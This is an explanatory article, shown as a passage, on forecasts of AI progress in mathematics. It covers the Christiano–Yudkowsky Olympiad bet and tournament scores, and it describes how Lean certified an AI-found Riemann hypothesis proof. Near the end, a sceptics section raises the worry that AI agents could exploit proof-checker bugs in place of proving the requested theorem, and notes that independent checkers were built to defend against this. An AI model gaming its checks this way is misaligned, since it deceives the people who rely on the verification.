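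Christiano had competed in the Olympiad, and he based his forecast on the types of problem in it. He thought machines could probably do the easy problems 1 and 4, most geometry, inequalities in three variables, and many equations in whole numbers or unknown functions. Some exams contain enough of these for a gold medal, and AI had four contests in which to meet one. He worried mainly that a traditional theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, would get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer earned gold. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, each of which needs its own trick.

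He later estimated that the easier skills would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. A system with those skills at all four contests would have a 34% to 59% chance of winning at least one gold. His 8% forecast therefore implies that he saw only about a 14% to 23% chance that somebody would build such a system in time.

One reader, a juror at a contest that shares part of its problem committee with the IMO, thought Christiano's 8% for a gold medal was too low compared with his 4% for solving the hardest problem. He argued that a solver for systems of polynomial equations could do the two geometry problems in a typical exam, so a gold would then need only an easy combinatorics problem and one more. He put the chance that AI could do the easy combinatorics by 2024 at over 50%. He also thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 exam without being close to solving problem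 6. Christiano agreed about 2015 but expected most exams to contain too many problems that AI could not solve.

Yudkowsky gave less of an argument. He had seen a Metaculus forecast, found it absurdly low and doubled it, which implies that the forecast was about 8%. He said he would want to see whatever measurements existed before saying how far above 16% he was. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky had a broader spread of expectations than he did.

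### Why the bet was worth one bit

They staked credibility instead of money. The amount follows from the logarithmic score.

| | AI wins gold | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Who gave the outcome more | Yudkowsky, 2 to 1 | Christiano, 1.095 to 1 |
| Difference in bits | 1 | 0.13 |

Someone who trusted both men equally at the start should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, and Christiano about 10% more than Yudkowsky without one. This is like a bet in which each man starts with 1,000 units of money and Christiano stakes 333 against 45 of Yudkowsky's. After a gold, Yudkowsky would have 1,333 and Christiano 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. The bet is fair if the true chance of a gold is 12%.

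Christiano said that if Yudkowsky believed the probability was higher than 16%, he should say so in advance. With a forecast of 32%, Yudkowsky would have won two bits for a gold and lost 0.44 bits otherwise. He did not raise his forecast, so they treated it as exactly 16%.

Another reader objected that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky after a single event would be far too much, since neither he nor Christiano had spent much effort on the question. Christiano agreed and said it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way. Some readers thought a gold medal more likely than either man did. One believed that most people in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him.

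### Forecasts of test scores

Unlike the Olympiad question, the MATH test had a running score that forecasters could follow. It consists of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a single final answer that a computer can check. In 2021 the best AI system got 6.9% of them right.

That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the company Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% for June 2022 and expected scores of about 50% only in 2025. The result for June 2022 was 50.3%, set by a Google model called Minerva. The forecasters had expected the score to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. The test was only months old when they started, so they had hardly any trend to extend. A trader on Manifold posted Steinhardt's account of the results to the market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky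 bet, as a sign that progress had gone far faster than predicted.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

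Participants in the tournament forecast when AI would win gold at the Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035, and the median domain expert, a participant who specialised in the question's subject, expected it in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025 and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The tournament also covered three tests of AI: MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

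| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' advantages would add up to 6 bits, and the evidence would favour their view of AI by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single event, the fair figure is closer to the average advantage of 1.5 bits, or just under 3 to 1.

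Three contests remained after the tournament, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so a 2.3% chance over all three is less than 1% for each. To reach an even chance by the median date of 2035, the yearly chance must then average 6.5%. The experts' figures imply about 3% for each of the three contests and 11% a year from 2026 to 2030. Both groups seem to have believed that AI needed several years of development before much could happen.

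### Prices from silver to gold

A Manifold market on the bet opened soon after Christiano wrote down his forecast. Early on, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. He called the trade a bargain but noted that it would lock up his money for years. That gave traders who thought the price was too high a reason not to correct it, so 40% may have been higher than what informed people believed. It still turned out to be a much better forecast than 2.3%.

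Metaculus opened the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) on 8 March 2021. Like the original Grand Challenge, it requires the AI to be open-source.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that the systems took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. Christiano later called his picture of what machines could do "a pretty good match" for the result. Traders on Manifold pushed the price up by 20 points in one step on the news.

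| Forecast | When | Price or median |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | early 2022 | 40% |
| Metaculus, open-source gold | after the silver of July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Manifold, gold at the 2025 contest | September 2024 | 65% |
| Metaculus, open-source gold | later | April 2026 |
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | before the 2025 contest | 45% |
| Metaculus, open-source gold | just before the 2025 contest | June 2026 |
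| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | 19 July 2025 | 93% |

The 65% comes from Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which held the AI to the human time limits but allowed a month after the contest for reporting. At some point after the 2024 contest, traders on another Manifold market, *What will be the first year that an AI gets gold*, put 82% on 2025. That market took its rules from the one that stood at 45%, so at least one of the two prices must have been far off, unless opinion changed a lot in between.

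Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of June 2026 for gold by an open-source system, a stricter requirement than Manifold's. Metaculus only accepts an attempt on the most recent exam, and June 2026 is a month before that year's contest, so the median implies about even odds of gold on the 2025 exam. Their median for gold by any publicly available language model was 10 January 2026, according to a list on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

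Before the contest, Christiano posted detailed rules for judging the bet on Manifold. The system had to be complete before 15 July 2025, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and had to submit one proof per problem, and only complete solutions would count. A company could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches, but could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

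The two forecasts did not cover quite the same event. Yudkowsky had said the capability would exist by the end of 2025, perhaps shown on old problems that the system had not trained on. Christiano said he would have put a far higher probability on that, and 10% on an attempt at the 2025 exam at any time up to December.

In the same post, written before the outcome was known, he discussed why his 8% already looked low. He thought he had overestimated how hard the tasks in his own field were, which he called a classic mistake. He also thought that wanting to stay consistent with his first guess had kept his final figure down. But he did not think this was the main reason, because public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

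### The gold of July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google had entered the contest and OpenAI had not, and that the IMO certified Google's result. Three former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's answers. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reports that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Both worked within the time limit and in ordinary language, without anyone first translating the problems into a formal language.

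Problem 6, about the best way to tile a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares, was also hard for the students. According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), 569 of the 630 students got no points on it and six solved it completely.

Some of the people who ran the contest disputed how official the grading was. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators, who settle the marks, to judge proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and consult each other and the team leaders. *IMO 2025* calls the phrase "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best. This hardly mattered for the bet, because Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

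Google had also trained its system on a selection of high-quality solutions and added general hints on IMO problems to its instructions, according to its account in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Sceptics of such bets had worried for years that a model could win by having seen similar problems, but contestants prepare in the same way, and many work through every past Olympiad problem.

Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve YES. His forecast was further off than the 8% suggests, because he had pictured a theorem prover getting lucky with an easy cutoff. In 2025 gold required 35 points, and two general-purpose language models reached it by writing ordinary proofs, unlike AI companies' earlier approaches, according to GDN Online. His forecast for the hardest problem held up, as no AI solved it under his conditions in any of the four years. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics,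 the kind he had thought hardest for a language model.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* mainly argues that models available in the spring of 2025 already had most of the ability needed. In March no model did well at first on the American national olympiad, but some seemed close to solving several of its problems, and Google's Deep Think solved one of the harder ones by May. The exam's mix of difficulty also helped. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* rates three of the six problems at 7 on a scale of difficulty, two at 8 and one at 9, so a system that could solve everything up to 8 would get exactly the 35 points needed for gold.

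On the same exam, the released models scored below 40%, or fewer than 17 points, according to *MathArena* (2025), so anyone watching only those models would have expected less. The unreleased systems scored more than twice as high, with a lead of over 18 points. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO ten days after the market on the bet had jumped to 93%.

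### How the forecasts of gold scored

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| Manifold, early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 1.3 bits |
| Manifold, before the 2025 contest | 45% | 0.30 | 1.2 bits |
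| Manifold, September 2024 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.6 bits |

The questions differ slightly, and the last two forecasts had the advantage of being made after an AI had reached the silver-medal standard. Every forecast made in 2021 or 2022 scored worse than a 50% forecast, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of one bit. The superforecasters' Brier score was only a little worse than the experts', but their logarithmic score was 1.9 bits worse because the experts had given the outcome 3.7 times the probability.

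Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also said that gold probably would not happen, and his 16% forecast was far less accurate than the prices set by play-money traders. The result is one bit of evidence, the amount they had agreed on, for his claim that Christiano's range was too narrow.

### The contest of 2026

After the 2025 contest, Alexander Wang, a student with three IMO golds, gave even odds that an AI would get a perfect score the following year, according to TBPN Digest. This happened at the July 2026 contest in Shanghai. Huawei, with a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), with dots-note-3.0, both announced scores of 42 out of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

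The companies got the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that its rules for the test banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its answers. According to Chen, dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in a family of three, and the company planned to make it open-source.

Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each, according to GMA Network. His test was informal, but six perfect scores, a year after the best systems had failed on problem 6, mean that this exam can no longer measure further progress by the best systems. By then forecasters had moved on to research-level problems.

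### Simple rules against forecasters

The tournament's organisers compared its participants with two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either forecast over the 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

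The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the extended trend.

The choice of questions favored the simple rules. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that expects nothing unusual does well on those. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of no change would have been the worst possible, because it amounts to a zero probability of a gold medal. There was also no trend to extend, because no AI had an Olympiad score in 2022. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for starting from a simple rule than for relying on the rule alone.

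The participants made the opposite error on green technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both, though they had been closer on AI. A simple explanation is that the experts expected more change on every subject, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen and carbon capture.

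If so, the experts' better score on AI may have little to do with their knowledge of it. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts of AI progress have not always been too low. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. It used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so later news could not have influenced it. People who remembered such results in 2022 had some reason to be cautious about predicting rapid AI progress.

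### What a miss at 2.3% proves

Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Suppose again that someone was 90% sure beforehand that the forecasters were well calibrated, and thought that if they weren't, the events they called unlikely would really happen 25% of the time. The gold medal is 11 times as likely under that alternative, so the person's confidence in the forecasters drops from 90% to 45%. With the experts' 8.6% forecast, it drops to 76%.

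That overstates the case, because the Olympiad question was the most surprising of the four AI results among 38 resolved questions. If each of the 38 had one outcome with a 2.3% chance, independently of the others, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of those outcomes occurred. The worst miss in a list of that length will usually be a bad one, even if the forecasters are perfect.

The other three AI results make luck a less likely explanation. The superforecasters gave each of them a probability below 21%, and all four errors were in the same direction. This is good evidence that they underestimated how fast AI was improving between 2022 and 2025. But the four results are so closely related that they are poor evidence of the superforecasters' calibration on other subjects, where the group did about as well as anyone.

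The organisers also found correlations close to zero between participants' performance on the 38 questions and their views about the risk of human extinction and other disasters by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts at 9%, so the experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he has and lose 0.12 if he has not.

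## Predictions of theorems proved and checked by machine, 1958 to 2026

Forecasts that a computer would prove a new theorem are much older than forecasts about the Olympiad, and the first well-known one included a deadline.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in the journal *Operations Research* that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They had some reason for optimism because, with Cliff Shaw, they had written a program called the Logic Theorist. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. One of its proofs was shorter than the book's, but all 38 theorems were already known.

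The prediction had failed by 1968. The logician Hao Wang had written programs that proved hundreds of *Principia* theorems within minutes, but those theorems weren't new either. The closest case came in 1966, when a program called SAM helped settle an open question about lattices, a kind of ordered structure. That result was new but minor, and a person guided the program towards it.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem was clearly important, but they designed the argument themselves and used a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. The first result that fits most of Simon and Newell's wording came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture after a search of about eight days. Herbert Robbins had asked in 1933 whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or"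 and "not".

Simon and Newell's prediction about theorems took 38 years to come true instead of ten, if the Robbins conjecture counts as important. A stricter judge could date it to 20 May 2026, 68 years after the prediction, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about equal distances between points in the plane. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the Robbins conjecture counts, both predictions took nearly four times as long as forecast.

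### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, and combined the answers into a median for each task, the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do it.

| Task | Median in the 2016 survey | Median in the 2023 survey | When AI did it |
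|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 34 years (2050) | 10 years or less (by 2033) | late 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 43 years (2059) | 22 years (2045) | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | not asked | 27 years (2050) | 2026 |

The Putnam is a yearly contest for North American undergraduates, marked out of 120. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. That exam was already a year old, but in December a system from Axiom Math solved all twelve problems on the 2025 exam, most of them within the contest's time limit. The median forecast from 2016 had put this kind of result about 25 years later.

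The date for theorem-proving depends on how the question was worded. Erdős's distance conjecture had been open since 1946 when AI disproved it, and nine mathematicians signed a 19-page paper on the disproof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. One of them, Timothy Gowers, called it a milestone. The disproof satisfies the 2023 question. The 2016 question also required AI to prove such theorems routinely, without help, and to come up with the theorems too. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. That release meets the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that it meets the third, because it was mostly about questions that people had posed.

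On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reports that a computer had already checked the solution in Lean. The announcement came three years after the median respondent in 2023 had predicted a wait of 27 years.

The median expected wait for journal-quality theorems fell from 43 years to 22 over seven years, or by about three years per calendar year, though some of that fall may come from the easier wording. Extending this trend would have put the wait at zero around 2031, which is five years late, while the later median itself was nineteen years late. But between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the average forecast date for the 32 tasks in both years' surveys moved only about one year earlier.

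If the chance was the same every year, a median of 27 years implies a 7% chance within three years, and a median of 22 implies 9%. Those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.86 and 0.83, about the same as the score for Paul Christiano's 8% forecast of the Olympiad gold. The true scores are probably worse, because many researchers must have thought that AI needed years of development first, which would put their chance for the first three years below these figures.

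### Individual predictions

The mathematician Terence Tao made the best-known forecast for 2026. In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, he wrote that he expected 2026-level AI, used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers, to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". This came true. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, November 2026) lists a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow that three mathematicians wrote with heavy AI assistance, along with a Lean version. "Trustworthy" is most accurate when AI is used with proof checkers, as Tao specified. If anything, he was too cautious, because AI did more than a co-author's share in some of the year's results, completing nearly all of the work.

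Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher now at the start-up Math, Inc., argued in a 2020 paper that automatic formalisation, in which a computer learns to read ordinary mathematics and write formal proofs of it, was a promising route to general reasoning. The paper set no date. Automatic formalisation has since worked. Math, Inc.'s system Gauss helped finish formalising Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions in five days, and the much larger proof for 24 dimensions took two weeks, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

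Szegedy also forecast a superhuman AI mathematician, at first for 2029 and then, from 2024, for 2026. The forecast looks correct if "superhuman" means better at proving stated conjectures, since AI settled thirteen well-known problems in the year to December 2026 and people working without it settled none. It is much less clear that AI is better than the best people at choosing problems or building theories. He has since said that "the problem-solving aspect of mathematics will basically vanish", in an article that nymnympseudonym reposted on a forum. Nobody can score that prediction because it has no date or test.

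Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he explains that he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In a forum article, he said that a tool might appear within five years that would quickly formalise the whole proof. On 4 September 2026, when Buzzard's project was about two years old, Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalised the whole proof in 11 days, in 13.4 million lines.

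Buzzard did not think mathematicians learned anything about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof, but he thought they learned what automatic formalisation could do. In November he introduced Taylor (2026), a guest post in *Lean for the working mathematician* with instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers in Lean. He wrote that he would probably not have believed this in 2024.

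Some shorter-term forecasts came close. Josef Urban wrote in January 2026 that formalisation "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026", according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), expected AI to check well-written proofs through Lean in the "near future", and this happened in less than two years. He also thought the best mathematicians would do fine because they could find proofs beyond an AI's reach, but that prediction has held up poorly.

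William Gasarch scored his own predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). The conjecture says roughly that for certain puzzles with many overlapping constraints, no fast algorithm can tell the almost solvable ones from the hopeless ones. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he was thinking it would take another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came seven months later.

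| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Important new theorem by 1968 | 1996 at the earliest | 28 years late or more |
| Tao, 2023 | Trustworthy co-author in 2026 | AI did more than this | Met |
| Szegedy, 2020 | Automatic formalisation | Practical in 2026 | Met, but with no date |
| Szegedy, 2024 | Superhuman mathematician by 2026 | True of proving, doubtful otherwise | Too vague |
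| Buzzard, from 2024 | Fermat reduced to 1980s results within five years | Whole proof formalised in 2026 | Came about three years early |
| Urban, 2026 | Formalisation may become easy in 2026 | It did | Met, though "may" risks little |
| Gasarch, 2026 | Unique Games proof in 10 to 20 years | Seven months | Came at least nine years early |

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof, separated by the symbol `:=`. This one says that any whole number added to itself gives an even number:

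```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line reads "for every natural number n, there is a k such that n + n = 2k". The second line proves it by using n itself as k, then calling `omega`, a procedure for simple arithmetic with whole numbers, to show that n + n = 2n. Lean turns every proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will continue with only a warning, so checkers also list the assumptions that a theorem depends on. A finished proof should rely on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

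Longer proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which according to Thomas Hales has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formalising a proof by hand is slow. Hales proved in 1998 that nobody can stack equal spheres more densely than grocers stack oranges. The formal version of his proof took about 20 years of human work and runs to 500,000 lines.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, but the kernel does not check whether the statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone writes that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and every *n* of at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would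 reject any proof of it.

A mistake that makes a formal statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because the weaker statement may be easy to prove. Short statements are easy to inspect, but some depend on long chains of definitions. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was Axiom's proof of it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that makes the theorem false, but not against one that makes it too easy.

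Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of a paper. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found about 38 whose code does not state the main result. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, the code proves a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but somebody who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main result.

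### Checking the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files totaling about 17 million lines. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such code, and the Lean community worked through them within a day.

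| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | A definition is subtly wrong | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Parts are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | The code changes a definition or adds an axiom | Two comparison tools found an exact match |
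| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in the kernel | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The excluded numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "obvious" zeros. The formula has *n* + 1 where a textbook might have *n* because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The true zeta function is infinite at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so the condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes the artificial value there.

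Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks on the day of the release and logged them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All the files had compiled by 16:43 Universal Time. He found that the code relied only on the three standard axioms and that the 8,322 Mathlib files it used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. He then exported the proof as 62 gigabytes of plain data and ran it through checkers that other people had written independently of Lean's kernel. Among them, nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three.

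Two older checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it, so their failure does not indicate an error. Five files exceeded a third checker's step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it.

The community used a tool called Comparator to confirm that the code proved the right theorem. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator takes one file that states the theorem with its proof left blank and another with the full proof, and allows only listed axioms. For the Riemann hypothesis, the first file imported only Mathlib, so Alpöge's code could not affect what the statement meant. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof.

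Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on his university's computers and found no errors either (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. The result doesn't depend on trusting Claude, because the checkers are ordinary programs and Sutherland published the files and commands. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can rerun the fastest check in minutes.

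### Why no readable proof came with it

Alpöge released only the Lean code. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he said the argument drew on "an astounding amount of mathematics" that he was still absorbing, and that Claude's written version was an unreadable document of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later he admitted the page count was a joke, and that the real count was about 60,000. He had deliberately let the text grow, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

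He was right about that. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the earlier proof. They also made a more readable version of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the shorter version, and all six accepted it after five hours.

The 76,000 lines of Lean explain little to a reader. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it leaves unproved, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still lacks one key estimate. Formalisers sometimes measure the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by that of the human one (Computational Complexity, 2026).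 Nobody can calculate it for the Riemann hypothesis yet, because there is no complete human proof.

### The sceptics and the replies

Scott Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. He still bet on the Riemann proof. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had retracted an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

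In its October release, OpenAI published 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has withdrawn three, all without Lean code. If papers with Lean code failed at the same rate, two or three of them should also have been withdrawn, and the chance of no withdrawals would be about 9%. But the three withdrawals came from a sign error, so they may amount to a single failure, which weakens the evidence that papers with Lean code fail less often.

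Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, gives a better reply in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026). In 2026 AI had become very good at finding kernel bugs, and people worried that AI agents would exploit one instead of proving what they were asked to. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted. In response to the worry, he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. He had only just finished it when the Riemann proof appeared. A false proof would have had to get past con-leche and several other checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

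Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen object to inferring from a Lean check that the accompanying written proof is correct. Torres reports that they showed the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but the written argument, which mathematicians would read and reuse, may still be wrong. The objection does not apply to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge published only the Lean code and kept back Claude's written version.

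Others doubt that a certificate can replace peer review. *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* (Chu, 2026) argues that extensive review is the real test, and that it is close to impossible without a written proof of reasonable length. This is a weak argument about correctness, and an event on the same day made it look weaker. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the manuscript for months, but according to Torres, within about eight hours several people had reported problems that they found with AI models.

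Chu's objection is much stronger as a point about understanding. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Lean can help with that when people do the formalising. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin formalised it with only minor corrections and, according to Lean (2026), simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze called the software an assistant in getting through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

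After the October release, enthusiasts called for formalising all of mathematics as fast as possible. Some of the strongest warnings against haste come from people who build these tools. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the aim but say that a careless rush would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. The need for care is clearest with definitions. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was ready and vetted before anyone had a proof, which is a large part of why 17 million lines could be certified in a single day.

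## Forecasts of an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, 2020 to 2026

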